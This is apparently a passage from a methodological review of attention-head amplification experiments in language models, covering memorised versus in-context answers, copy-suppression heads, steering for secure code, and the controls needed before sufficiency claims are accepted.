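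They then tested both heads on all 62,992 prompts. Without an intervention, the model gave the in-context answer 26% of the time and the memorised answer 43% of the time. Reversing the memory head with a multiplier of −0.7 raised in-context answers to 86.2% (88% in the paper's abstract) and cut memorised answers to 4%. Amplifying the same head raised memorised answers only from 43% to 50%. Amplifying the in-context head raised in-context answers by about 12 percentage points.

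### Why reversal worked better than amplification

If head 15.7 produces memorised answers, amplifying it should bring back Warsaw on prompts where the model would otherwise output London, but it seldom did. Assuming amplification never replaced a memorised answer with a different one, the probability of sufficiency (PS) is (0.50 − 0.43)/(1 − 0.43), or 0.12. The same calculation gives a PS of 0.81 for reversal producing in-context answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reversing this head's signal is sufficient for copying from the prompt, but weak evidence that amplifying it is sufficient for recall.

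Reversal doesn't show that the head is necessary for recall either. Suppose the rest of the model favours Warsaw by 0.5 and the head adds 1. Removing the head leaves Warsaw ahead by 0.5. Multiplying its output by −0.7 puts London ahead by 0.2, so reversing the head changes the answer even though removing it doesn't.

The reversal also changed the head's contribution more than the amplification did. A multiplier of −0.7 changes the contribution by 1.7 times its normal strength, while the amplification multiplier, given as 1.5 in the appendix charts, changes it by only half its normal strength. The same charts give the reversal multiplier as −1.5, so it is unclear which value Yu and colleagues used on the full set. They chose the multipliers that worked best on the tuning prompts, so stronger amplification presumably did no better, but the two results are still not directly comparable.

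The wording of the answers suggests another explanation, that the reversed head was making the model repeat the prompt's sentence as well as recall the real capital less often. After the reversal, answers that began with the prompt's phrase "The capital of" and the country's name rose from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92% of these gave the false capital. Before the reversal, the model gave neither capital on about 31% of prompts, often because it just repeated the country's name. That share fell to about 10%, which accounts for roughly a third of the gain in in-context answers.

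A head that normally suppresses copying could produce this asymmetry. Reversing it would increase copying, while amplifying it would reduce copying without supplying the word "Warsaw". Yu and colleagues suggest a compatible explanation for the weak result, which is that models seem to store facts largely in their MLPs, so changing attention alone may not be enough to retrieve them.

Yu and colleagues found signs that head 15.7 deals with geography. When they decomposed its value and output matrices into their main directions, many of them favoured place names and nationalities. But head 11.11 had a similar effect on the answers, and its weights had no such clear pattern. The geographical content may therefore be incidental to the effect. When they applied the same heads and multipliers to CounterFact, a dataset of facts from many fields, the model gave fewer memorised and in-context answers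 and more invalid ones.

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the behavioural part of the study on 31 models, but not the head scaling. Larger models still tended to favour memorised answers, but the wording of the prompt had a large effect. Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital on 0% of prompts with the original question and on 95% when a sentence beginning "Of course" replaced it. Stating the falsehood twice instead of once raised in-context answers to between 85% and 97% in every Pythia model tested, about the same level as reversing head 15.7. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the original study's, because the 2026 paper compared only the probabilities of the two cities. Even so, a change of wording can shift answers by far more than the 7 points gained by amplifying the memory head.

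### Multiplying attention to the false word

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) obtained a much larger effect in *Competition of Mechanisms* by changing less of the model. They built 10,000 prompts from CounterFact, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small favoured the false word over the true one on 96% of them.

Ortu and colleagues measured how much each head directly favoured one word over the other. Two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, accounted for about 70% of the total contribution in favour of the true word, but both attended mainly to the false word, as did the heads that favoured copying it. The outputs of L10H7 and L11H10 gave the false word logits of −1.13 and −1.05, the lowest of any heads in the model. They also gave the true word a lower logit than the average head in their layers did. Ortu and colleagues concluded that these two heads help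 the true word by penalising the false one.

They then multiplied the post-softmax attention weight that each of the two heads gave to the false word from the last position. Of the multipliers they tried (2, 5, 10 and 100), 5 worked best, raising the share of factual answers in GPT-2 from about 4% to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same intervention on three heads raised it from 30% to 50%. Removing the two GPT-2 heads reduced the share from 4.13% to 0.65%.

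The two heads normally lower the logit of the false word, "Google", by about 2.2 in total. If all of that comes from their attention to the false word, a multiplier of 5 lowers the logit by about 10.9, ignoring normalisation. "Google" can then fall below "Apple" even if no extra recall raises the logit of "Apple".

Yu and colleagues had scaled everything their head read from the prompt. Ortu and colleagues suggest that their result may be stronger partly because their intervention was narrower, and partly because they used different prompts and a wider range of topics.

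### The effect replicates

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, repeated the experiment on the same two models. These are their counts for GPT-2 on the original 10,000 prompts:

| Multiplier α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | 65 | 412 | 1,377 | 5,032 | 5,274 | 70 |

The best multiplier was 10 instead of 5, but the difference was small. At α = 10, PS is at least (5,274 − 412)/9,588, or 0.51. At α = 100, the intervention destabilised the model, which mostly gave neither the true word nor the false one.

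Campregher and colleagues also amplified four random selections of heads from the same layers. Up to α = 10, the model mostly kept repeating the falsehood. At higher values it sometimes produced neither answer. This control makes it unlikely that the gain came simply from disturbing attention in the late layers.

The effect also held when the sentences were changed. When the two sentences had different structures, such as a first sentence beginning with "Consider" and a plain second one, factual answers rose from 2,186 to 7,651 at α = 5. When both began with "Consider", they rose from 45 to 4,481, and the best multiplier was 10. Campregher and colleagues think matching sentences strengthen the tendency to copy, so overcoming it takes a larger multiplier.

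Another replication, *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, confirmed that the conflict in GPT-2 occurs mostly in later layers and depends on a subset of specialised heads. By this point the sufficiency claim looked strong, because amplifying two particular heads reliably produced more factual answers and amplifying random heads did not.

### What the heads suppress

Campregher and colleagues report that Ortu and colleagues called L10H7 and L11H10 "factual recall heads". The name suggests that the heads retrieve facts, although Ortu and colleagues had described a form of suppression. Even if the heads only suppress words, they might target statements that the model treats as false, or any word that the model is about to copy from the prompt. Campregher and colleagues had reason to suspect the more general kind of suppression, because they noted that amplification in the study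 by Yu and colleagues never raised the share of factual answers above 20%. The 20% figure probably refers to the tuning prompts on which the model had started by copying, since the share on the full set reached 50%.

All of these roles predict more factual answers when the prompt contains a falsehood. They differ when the prompt contains the truth:

| Proposed role | Amplification when the prompt is false | Amplification when the prompt is true |
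|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | More true answers | True answers stay common |
| Suppressing false statements | More true answers | True answers stay common |
| Suppressing copying in general | More true answers | Fewer true answers |

Campregher and colleagues replaced each false word with the true one, giving prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". The share of true answers fell steadily as they raised the multiplier α. In GPT-2, it was below 90% at α = 5 and below 70% at α = 10. In Pythia-6.9B, it was also below 70% at α = 10, and the model's other answers were mostly "the" or "also". Amplifying the supposed factual recall heads made both models less likely to state a fact that was in the prompt.

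The decline at α = 5 is much smaller than the effect on false prompts, which might seem to suggest that the heads do target falsehoods to some extent. But general suppression can explain both results. Suppose copying adds 5 to the score of whichever company the prompt names, memory adds 3 to "Apple", and the two heads subtract 1 from the copied word at normal strength and 5 when amplified:

| Word | False prompt, α = 1 | False prompt, α = 5 | True prompt, α = 1 | True prompt, α = 5 |
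|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Google | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the false prompt, amplification changes the answer from "Google" to "Apple". With the true prompt, "Apple" stays ahead of "Google", but its score drops from 7 to 3. If "the" scores 3.5 on the true prompt, amplification makes it the answer.

The test doesn't rule out partial selectivity. Heads that suppressed false words strongly and true words weakly would also lower the share of true answers. Comparing how far each head lowers the same word's logit in true and false prompts would help settle this. Campregher and colleagues describe their random-head control only for the false prompts. It would have been useful on the true ones too, although random heads didn't interfere much with copying at moderate multipliers, so scaling arbitrary heads probably wouldn't cause the decline.

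#### Where the factual answers came from

If the heads suppress copying and don't retrieve facts, amplifying them should work best when the model can easily find the right answer without them. About 62% of the GPT-2 prompts contained the answer in the subject's name, as in "Honda Aviator". At α = 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the others. On 45% of the prompts without such a hint, it gave neither the true nor the false word, so amplification stopped it from repeating the falsehood but didn't lead it to the fact.

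Pythia-6.9B depended less on hints. Only 29% of its prompts contained the answer, and on the rest, amplification raised the share of factual answers from about 30% to about 40%. Campregher and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger model recalls more facts. That fits the suppression account, because a model that recalls more facts can give more true answers when copying weakens.

In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues provide similar evidence from a different kind of prompt. After the false statement, they asked a question such as "What company developed iPhone?" instead of repeating the sentence. They kept 4,329 prompts on which GPT-2 answered with either the true or the false word, then amplified the same two heads at α = 5:

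| Answer | Before amplification | After amplification |
|---|---|---|
| True word | 2,158 | 2,751 |
| False word | 2,171 | 175 |
| Neither | 0 | 1,403 |

The model gave 1,996 fewer false answers but only 593 more true ones. Dotsinski and colleagues give the final share of true answers as 94.02%, which leaves out every prompt where the model gave neither the true nor the false answer. With those prompts included, the share is about 64%. The reported percentage makes the heads look much better at producing facts than they are.

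### The earlier account of head L10H7

Before Ortu and colleagues published their study, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues had explained much of this behaviour in *Copy Suppression* (2023), which examined what L10H7 does on ordinary web text. They describe three steps, using the phrase "All's fair in love and" as an example. Earlier parts of the model predict "love", a word already in the text. L10H7 attends back to "love" and then lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

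Part of the evidence came from the head's weights. For 84.70% of the tokens (words and word pieces) in GPT-2's vocabulary, when L10H7 attended to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most. A separate, simplified calculation tested whether the head attends to the token that the model is currently predicting. The predicted token received the highest attention score for 95.72% of the vocabulary. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation doesn't fully represent the head's attention on real text.

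They then removed everything from L10H7's output except the parts that fit copy suppression. The remaining parts preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions, measured against a baseline that replaced its output with an average. This is unusually strong evidence for a head's role because the test covered the general text the model learned to predict, not only prompts designed around one task. The result doesn't show exactly when the head acts or how strongly, and it leaves almost a quarter of the direct effect unexplained.

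In the Mary and John task, L10H7 and L11H10 work against the correct answer, "Mary", because the model is about to copy that word. They don't usually lower its score enough to change the answer. A researcher might conclude that these heads favour mistakes after studying only this task, or that they favour the truth after studying only false statements. L10H7 also suppressed continuations in repeated sequences of random tokens, where no answer is true or false.

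McDougall and colleagues suggest that such heads may form to correct other heads that copy too readily. Later work in Pythia by Dahiya and Blondin is consistent with this idea. They found that heads that copy the repeated name affect the answer before the main suppressing head becomes active.

### Changes of subject, wording and model

Dotsinski and colleagues found a problem in the original GPT-2 dataset. Ortu and colleagues had reported keeping only prompts whose facts the model could complete correctly without the false statement, but GPT-2 did so for 5,179 of the 10,000. On a newly filtered set of 6,098 prompts, amplifying the two heads still raised the factual share from 4.98% to 46.15%, so the original effect didn't depend on the faulty filtering.

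After amplification, true answers outnumbered false ones only for vehicles, computers, and internet and telecoms. More than half of the original prompts concerned vehicles or computers, and their product names often included the manufacturer. Dotsinski and colleagues also tried a different set of facts, but only 228 prompts passed their filters, too few to say much about individual subjects.

The prompt's first word also mattered. With "Validate" in place of "Redefine", amplification raised the factual share to 50.16%, but with "Review" the share reached only 30.83%. Asking a question produced 49.8% true answers before any amplification, slightly more than amplification achieved with the original wording.

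In Llama 3.1 8B, amplifying the attention of the two heads that most favoured the true word raised factual answers from 15% to only 22%. The heads with the largest direct contributions may not be the important ones in this model, or factual recall may depend on more heads. Dotsinski and colleagues couldn't tell which. They call these interventions "ablation" even when multiplying attention by 5, which makes it easy to misread the results as effects of removing heads.

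Campregher and colleagues found that the heads' behaviour also varies by subject. In GPT-2, each of the strongest heads favoured the same side in every subject, though by different amounts. Pythia-6.9B was less consistent. Its head L24H5 favoured the prompt's false word when the answer was a place but the true word when it was a language. The head's contribution averaged only 0.03 over all prompts, so a researcher looking at averages would probably ignore it. These figures measure direct contributions, and Campregher and colleagues did not amplify the heads separately for each subject.

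### Causing an output and having a role

Amplifying L10H7 and L11H10 did cause GPT-2 to give more factual answers. The replications support that claim, and the test with true statements doesn't contradict it. But this effect wasn't enough to infer the heads' role. A head's role is what it does across the situations in which the model uses it, whereas an amplification test measures the change in one behaviour on a chosen set of prompts. Many different roles can produce the same result on those prompts, and testing more prompts of the same kind can't distinguish between them.

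More accurately, increasing these heads' attention to a word in the prompt makes GPT-2 less likely to repeat that word. The model then gives the true answer if that is its next-best candidate. Unlike the name "factual recall head", this description predicts the failures on prompts without hints and the loss of true answers when the prompt is correct. Amplifying such heads to make a model more truthful could therefore also make it ignore accurate information in a document.

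Labels such as "memory head" and "context head" may not hold from one kind of false prompt to another. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) removed heads from Gemma-2b, first on prompts with a single false sentence and then on prompts with a coherent false paragraph. For two of the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the false answer on the single-sentence prompts, removal lowered it on the paragraph prompts. Removing head (9, 3), for example, raised the probability by 0.13 with the single sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph.

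Another problem was that removing more heads did not always have a larger effect. With the false paragraphs, removing the one head whose removal helped most raised the probability of the memorised answer from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14, although removing any one of them alone had helped. Li and colleagues suggest that changes to earlier heads alter the inputs to later heads, and therefore what the later heads do.

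The paper's method, JuICE, selects heads that have the desired effect across several types of prompt. It runs the model once to save those heads' outputs, then adds scaled copies of them in a second run, so that the added signals don't depend on the other interventions. This steered models toward memorised answers even when the prompt contained a persuasive false paragraph. The heads must have a consistent effect when scaled, but none of them has to be purely a memory head or a context head.

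## What confirms sufficiency, and what can imitate it

Amplifying a head can increase a behaviour even if the head normally does something quite different from what the researcher has in mind. The copy-suppressing heads in GPT-2 looked like fact-recalling heads until researchers tested them on true statements. How much a positive result shows therefore depends on which other explanations the experiment rules out.

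Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, provide a typical positive result. They gave language models eight earlier answers to a task, each with a score, and asked for a better one. Adding these examples to the prompt changed the probability the model gave to each of them, and the changes correlated with the scores, so the models tended to shift toward the better answers. Kaneko and Baldwin then selected heads whose query-key match scores rose with the examples' scores. They multiplied these heads' outputs by 1.5 or 0.5 and measured how the correlation changed:

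| Model | Selected heads, α = 1.5 | Random heads, α = 1.5 | Selected heads, α = 0.5 | Random heads, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | +18% | +2% | −35% | −3% |
| Llama3-70B | +23% | +4% | −42% | −2% |
| Olmo3-7B | +15% | +1% | −31% | −4% |
| Olmo3-32B | +21% | +3% | −38% | −1% |
| Qwen3-4B | +16% | +2% | −33% | −3% |

The random heads came from the same layers in the same proportions. Both multipliers change a head's output by half its normal strength, but the reduction had about twice the effect of the increase. The response to these heads was apparently already leveling off just above their normal strength.

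### Five premises and two conclusions

A researcher who argues from a result like this to a sufficiency claim relies on five premises:

1. The intervention changed only the named head, and by the stated amount.
2. The behaviour itself increased, and not just a score that usually goes with it.
3. Equal-sized changes to comparable heads did not have the same effect.
4. The researcher tested rival descriptions of the behaviour, and they fitted the results less well.
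5. The effect also appeared on prompts that played no part in choosing the head or the multiplier.

If all five are true, then strengthening this head by this factor increases the behaviour on prompts of this kind, and the effect does not come from disturbing the model in general. This conclusion is modest, but it is what sufficiency in the inducing sense requires.

A sufficiency test does not show that the model normally produces the behaviour through the tested head. Kaneko and Baldwin's results at α = 0.5 provide some of the missing evidence, since weakening the selected heads weakened the correlation in every model.

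### Whether only the named head changed

A description of an intervention can be wrong simply because the heads were miscounted. Kaneko and Baldwin report selecting 12 of 256 heads in Llama3-8B, but that model has 1,024 heads, in 256 groups of four that share keys and values. Each "head" in their count may therefore be a whole group, so they could have scaled as many as 48 heads.

Scaling even one head can give later layers inputs unlike any from training. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note that some experiments multiply internal features by up to 15. They examined three common interventions, not including head amplification, and in each case the altered vectors differed from natural ones more than natural vectors differed from each other.

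Patching can also move a vector outside its natural range without a large multiplier. Suppose a model's natural vectors have two coordinates and always lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the edge of the circle. Patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre, even though each coordinate is ordinary on its own.

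Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if it has no effect on later layers, or if it stays within the region that leads to the same behaviour. They call it pernicious if it activates parts of the network that natural inputs leave inactive, or if it changes behaviour in ways the experiment doesn't measure. Whether a departure is harmless or pernicious can depend on the claim being made. If α = 5 makes a model prefer "Mary" to "John", that remains true however strange the activations are, but their strangeness matters if a researcher uses the result to explain how the model ordinarily chooses "Mary".

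A simple check is to measure the length of the head's output on a large sample of ordinary text. Suppose it is usually 2 and never more than 5. Doubling a typical output gives a length of 4, which is within the natural range, but multiplying it by 5 gives 10, twice the natural maximum. An effect that is already visible at α = 2 is therefore much better evidence about normal operation than one that appears only at α = 5. This makes the small multiplier a strength of Kaneko and Baldwin's experiment, although an output of ordinary length can still be unusual in combination with the outputs of other heads.

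### Whether the behaviour itself increased

A score can improve because the intervention has damaged the model. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (Yan and Yao, 2026) shows how easily this happens. Yan and Yao tried to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write Python code with fewer security flaws by adding a vector to the outputs of chosen heads. The vector pointed from the heads' average output on vulnerable code to their average output on safe code. This method is steering rather than amplification, but both have the same measurement problem.

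Yan and Yao chose heads in two ways. They first trained a classifier, called a probe, on each head's output to tell safe code from vulnerable code, and ranked the heads by probe accuracy. They then set the output of each of the top 256 heads to zero, one at a time, and ranked these heads by how much this reduced the model's preference for the safe version. The two rankings had almost no correlation. For each type of flaw, the head with the largest causal effect ranked between about 65th and 250th by probe accuracy.

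They next steered the model using the top heads from each ranking. A code analyser counted vulnerable programs, and GPT-4.1 judged whether the programs worked. These are the changes in percentage points:

| Type of flaw | Vulnerable code, causally chosen heads | Vulnerable code, probe-chosen heads | Working code, causally chosen heads | Working code, probe-chosen heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | −5.8 | +1.4 | −18.6 | +4.2 |
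| Cross-site scripting | −37.3 | −2.0 | −11.8 | 0.0 |
| Code injection | −17.7 | −5.9 | −15.7 | 0.0 |
| Certificate checks | +1.9 | +3.9 | +19.6 | +14.0 |
| Unsafe deserialization | −45.1 | −41.2 | −3.9 | +11.8 |

The causally chosen heads did better than the probe-chosen heads at preventing vulnerable code for all five types of flaw, but they left the model with less working code for four of the five. Yan and Yao also report a combined score, the share of working code multiplied by the share of code without flaws. The causally chosen heads did better on that score only for cross-site scripting and certificate checks. The comparison is good evidence that accurate probes don't identify the heads with the most influence. It is weaker evidence that influential heads specifically control security, because steering them often damaged the code in other ways.

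In another experiment, Yan and Yao combined safety and correctness in a single vector. At strengths above 3, the model produced empty strings, repeated tokens or text that wasn't code. An analyser finds no vulnerabilities in an empty file, so broken output could be scored as perfectly secure. Yan and Yao treat such output as impossible to score.

A milder version of this objection applies to Kaneko and Baldwin's measure. Amplification strengthened the link between the scores and the probabilities of answers already in the prompt. The experiment didn't measure whether amplification also made the models write better new answers, which is the practical question.

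### Comparable heads and neutral prompts

Random heads are the usual control for general disruption, but the same multiplier can change different heads by very different amounts. If the candidate's output has length 4 and a control head's has length 1, setting α = 5 adds a vector of length 16 for the candidate and only 4 for the control. An equal-sized change to the control would need α = 17, which would push that head far outside its natural range. It is usually better to choose control heads whose outputs are about as long as the candidate's. Kaneko and Baldwin matched their random heads by layer but not by length, so part of the gap between 15–23% and under 5% could come from the selected heads having larger outputs.

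The number of random control sets matters too. A candidate set that was no different from a random one would still beat four random sets one time in five, and 19 random sets one time in 20. A very wide gap between the candidate and the random sets can be convincing with fewer sets, but only if the researcher reports how much the random sets' results vary.

Random heads can also be too weak a control, because most heads do very little on any given task. *Characterize Then Distill*, which studied how Qwen3-14B assigns diagnosis codes to hospital notes, compared three sets of 40 heads. The study ranked all 1,600 heads by their specific effect on the first letter of a code, then either removed a set or inserted its clean outputs into a run on another patient's notes:

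| Set of 40 heads | Preference for the letter lost on removal | Preference restored by insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked | 124% | 86% |
| Random | 4% | 4% |
| Bottom-ranked | 89% | −30% |

Removing the bottom-ranked set was nearly as destructive as removing the top-ranked set, because the bottom-ranked set included heads with large effects on the model in general. If the study had removed only the top-ranked and random sets, the top-ranked heads would have looked uniquely important. Insertion separated the sets much more clearly than removal did. A researcher who amplifies heads could add a similar control by also amplifying heads known to strongly affect unrelated tasks.

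The study measured general effects directly by repeating its procedure at positions where the model wasn't choosing an answer. It picked positions in the model's ordinary prose, assigned each a random letter as the "answer", and measured how removing each head changed the model's preference for that letter. After a standard correction for multiple tests, 309 of the 1,600 heads had a significant positive effect and 282 had a significant negative one. These effects may be real, because removing a head could slightly raise or lower the logits of capital letters everywhere, and a small but consistent shift becomes significant over enough positions.

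Suppose we test all 1,600 heads, 16 of them really are specific to a decision, and the test detects all 16. If it also flags 19% of the other 1,584, the rate at the empty positions, it produces about 306 false candidates. Only 5% of the flagged heads would be specific to the decision.

*Characterize Then Distill* corrects for this by subtracting each head's effect at the empty positions from its effect at real decisions. The corrected procedure flagged no heads when it tested one half of the empty positions against the other. The study ranked heads by removing them, but the same subtraction would work for amplification. If amplifying a head raises the logit of "Mary" by 1.2 on the test prompts and by 0.9 on prompts where no name belongs, only 0.3 of the increase is specific to the task.

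### Heads with several jobs

An effect can be real and specific to one head while the researcher's description of it is wrong. Kaneko and Baldwin describe their selected heads as tracking scores, but their prompts listed examples from lowest score to highest, so a head that simply attends more to recent text would also attend more to high-scoring examples.

Kaneko and Baldwin tried to rule out the possibility that the heads were tracking the examples' positions rather than their score labels. When they shuffled the labels, the correlation between the heads' match scores and the examples' scores fell to 0.03. The interpretation depends on which scores they used to calculate the correlation. If they used the original scores, the heads had followed the labels, as Kaneko and Baldwin argue. If they used the shuffled scores, heads that read the labels should have kept a high correlation, so the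 drop would point to position instead. They also fitted a regression that included position, and the score's coefficient was usually the largest or close to it, but sorted examples make score and position hard to separate. Amplifying the heads on prompts with the examples in random order would be a more direct test.

Other rival descriptions appear only when researchers look beyond the task. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) introduced an Anthropic tool for browsing what a head does across a broad sample of text, and used it on Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier research had found that one of the model's heads helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that the same head also links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". These three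 behaviours covered most of the examples they looked at.

Scaling up this head's output would strengthen all three behaviours. A researcher who amplified it only on text with line breaks might correctly report an effect on line breaking, but readers couldn't tell from the name "line-width head" that dates are affected too. Even an accurate description can have odd limits. The head attends strongly within years from 1000 to 1986 but not within later ones, which Luger and colleagues discovered only by trying each year in turn.

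A different head had seemed to select answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most strongly were of that kind. It appears to find and copy whatever earlier content the model is about to repeat. If so, amplifying it should also make the model more likely to repeat a speaker's name in a dialogue, which the multiple-choice description doesn't predict. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general function, but they have checked only a handful of examples and say they aren't fully convinced.

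Prompts built around a hypothesis can make it look more complete than it is. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, one of them wrongly. In 98% of the sentences, a third head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the other cities. In natural text, however, many of the head's strongest examples didn't clearly fit this pattern and some had nothing to do with places, so the pattern is only part of what the head does.

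None of these experiments involved amplification, and they cover only a few heads. Still, they suggest that reading a sample of the ordinary text on which a head is most active is an easy precaution to take before naming the head after a task.

### Choosing and tuning on the test data

Choosing the best of many settings on the test data tends to overstate a result. Yan and Yao, for example, tried 20 combinations of strength and number of heads, and tested each type of flaw on 51 programming tasks, or 70 for path traversal. With 51 tasks and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 7 percentage points. If none of the combinations had any effect and their errors were independent, the best would on average look about 13 points better than it was. The inflation is usually smaller because combinations tested on the same tasks share some of their errors.

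Yan and Yao disclose this and measured its effect on their final method, which uses separate vectors to steer toward safety and correctness. The combined score rose by an average of 25.5 points over the unmodified model when they chose the settings on the test tasks, and by 22.7 when they chose them on separate data. The gain for code injection shrank from 4.7 points to 0.9, but the gain for unsafe deserialization stayed at 73.3 because both searches led to the same settings. Tuning on the test tasks therefore inflated the small effects but made little difference to the large ones.

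Testing on new prompts doesn't correct every kind of inflation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction in a model's internal state. Patching in activity along that direction from a source prompt is supposed to make the model answer as it would on that prompt. As a reference, they patched the whole state just before the output, which by definition has the same effect as replacing the whole prompt. On a film-review task in six small models, patching the learned direction alone had 2.0 to 4.8 times that effect.

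A part can have a larger effect than the whole because the parts' effects approximately add up to the total, and some can be negative. If one direction contributes three times the total, the rest of the state must contribute about minus two times the total. Ordinary DAS training rewards larger effects, so it finds directions whose effects are normally offset by the rest of the state, which the patch leaves out. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, so that training aimed to match the total effect instead of maximizing the effect, most of the excess disappeared. The excess also appeared beyond the training prompts, and in one typical case the original method exceeded the total on all 100 test pairs.

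A researcher who searches for the multiplier with the largest effect runs a similar risk, although Tanyel and Ayvaz did not study amplification. A sensible check would be to compare the amplified effect with the largest effect the head has naturally, measured by patching in its output from prompts where the behaviour is strong. If that patch moves the logit difference by 0.6 and amplification moves it by 3.5, the head doesn't produce most of the amplified effect on those prompts.

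### Dormant pathways

An intervention can also produce the expected behaviour through a route that the model doesn't ordinarily use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that outputs whatever number x it receives. It stores x as three values, (x, 0, x), and calculates:

output = 0 · first + 2 · second + 1 · third

The third value carries the number to the output. The first value doesn't affect the output. The second, which Makelov and colleagues call dormant, is always zero, so it has no effect in practice, but it would change the output if something made it non-zero.

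If the source run has x = 5 and the target run has x = 1, patching along a direction that mixes the first and second values equally changes the target's stored values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the source run, even though the patch doesn't change the third value, which normally carries the number. The ignored first value differs between the runs, and the patch transfers part of that difference into the dormant second value, which changes the output.

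Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, using Mary and John prompts that differed only in the order of the names. In an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, patching one learned direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the entire activation increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned.

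Patching directions isn't always misleading. Patching a direction in the residual stream after the same layer reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, similar to the 123.6% from patching the whole stream at that position. Removing the part of the direction that the name mover heads can't read made little difference.

Tanyel and Ayvaz note that other researchers dispute the dormant-pathway interpretation. Makelov and colleagues themselves describe an equivalent view, in which the MLP contains two signals that normally cancel and the patch changes only one of them. They also concede that the distinction is artificial in the tiny network, where a change of coordinates makes the "illusory" direction look like the real one. Under either description, the 46.7% figure overstates what the MLP as a whole contributes to this task.

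Scaling a head's entire output avoids this problem, because it multiplies everything by the same factor and zeros stay zero. But it can still activate a dormant pathway in a later layer. Suppose a head's signal never exceeds 1 in ordinary text, and a later neuron responds only to signals above 3, adding 2 to Mary's logit for every unit above that level. With α = 5, a signal of 1 becomes 5 and Mary's logit rises by 4.

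This effect could be specific to the head, repeatable on new prompts and free of general damage. All five premises could be true, and the head would be sufficient in the inducing sense, even though the neuron would have no role in how the model normally chooses "Mary". The dose-response curve would show a warning sign, since this route would add nothing until α passed 3. The researcher could also record the neuron's activity on prompts where the model outputs "Mary" without amplification. Grant and colleagues constructed synthetic networks in which hidden pathways produce such misleading confirmation. Their examples show that this can happen, but not how often it happens when researchers amplify heads in language models.

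### What a convincing positive report contains

- **The operation:** what the researchers multiplied, by how much and at which token positions, and whether the head shares keys or values with others.
- **The size of the change:** the length of the amplified output compared with the head's longest outputs in ordinary text.
- **A dose-response curve:** several multipliers, starting close to 1 and including some that keep the head within its natural range.
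- **The behaviour:** a direct measure of it, along with the share of broken or irrelevant outputs and performance on an unrelated task.
- **Control heads:** results for many sets matched by number, layer and size of change, and for some heads with large general effects.
- **Neutral prompts:** the effect of the same amplification where the behaviour is not at stake.
- **Rival descriptions:** at least one kind of prompt on which they predict different results, and a sample of the ordinary text that activates the head most.
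- **Separate data:** different prompts for choosing heads, tuning the multiplier and measuring the final effect, with the number of settings tried and a confidence interval.
- **The scope of the claim:** the model, prompts and multipliers it covers. If the researchers also claim that the model normally works this way, they need evidence from the head at its usual strength.

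## What refutes sufficiency, and what can hide it

An experiment can refute a sufficiency claim only if the claim specifies a head, a behaviour, a set of prompts and a range of multipliers. No single test could refute "This head suppresses repeated names", but a null result could refute "Multiplying this head's output by up to 16 makes the model give Mary a higher probability than John on these prompts." Even then, the head might still have the effect with a multiplier of 50, on other prompts, or if it attended to a different word.

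A reversal is stronger evidence against sufficiency than a null result. If the behaviour steadily weakens as α rises, and matched controls don't change it, strengthening the head works against the behaviour on those prompts. A null result has several other possible explanations that need to be ruled out. The head may produce almost no output, or its output may carry the wrong information. It may depend on another component that is inactive. Later components may offset the change, or opposing heads may outweigh it. The behaviour may have no room to increase, the code may be scaling the wrong quantity, or the sample may be too small to detect the effect.

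### Amplifying a head before it has learned its function

By the end of training, head L8H9 in Pythia 160M gives 93% of its attention from the last word to the second "John", and its output directly lowers that name's logit by 6.22. Dahiya and Blondin went back to step 2,000 of 143,000, when the model ranks Mary above John on only 31.7% of prompts, and multiplied the head's output. The last column of this table is a rough prediction from the early head's direct effect on John's logit, which is −0.034:

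| Multiplier α | Measured logit difference | Predicted from the direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.753 | −0.753 |
| 2 | −0.744 | −0.719 |
| 4 | −0.720 | −0.651 |
| 8 | −0.655 | −0.515 |
| 16 | −0.535 | −0.243 |

Accuracy was still only 36.3% at α = 16. In Pythia 410M, multiplying the corresponding head's output by 16 raised the logit difference from −0.702 to −0.590 and accuracy from 29.3% to 32.7%.

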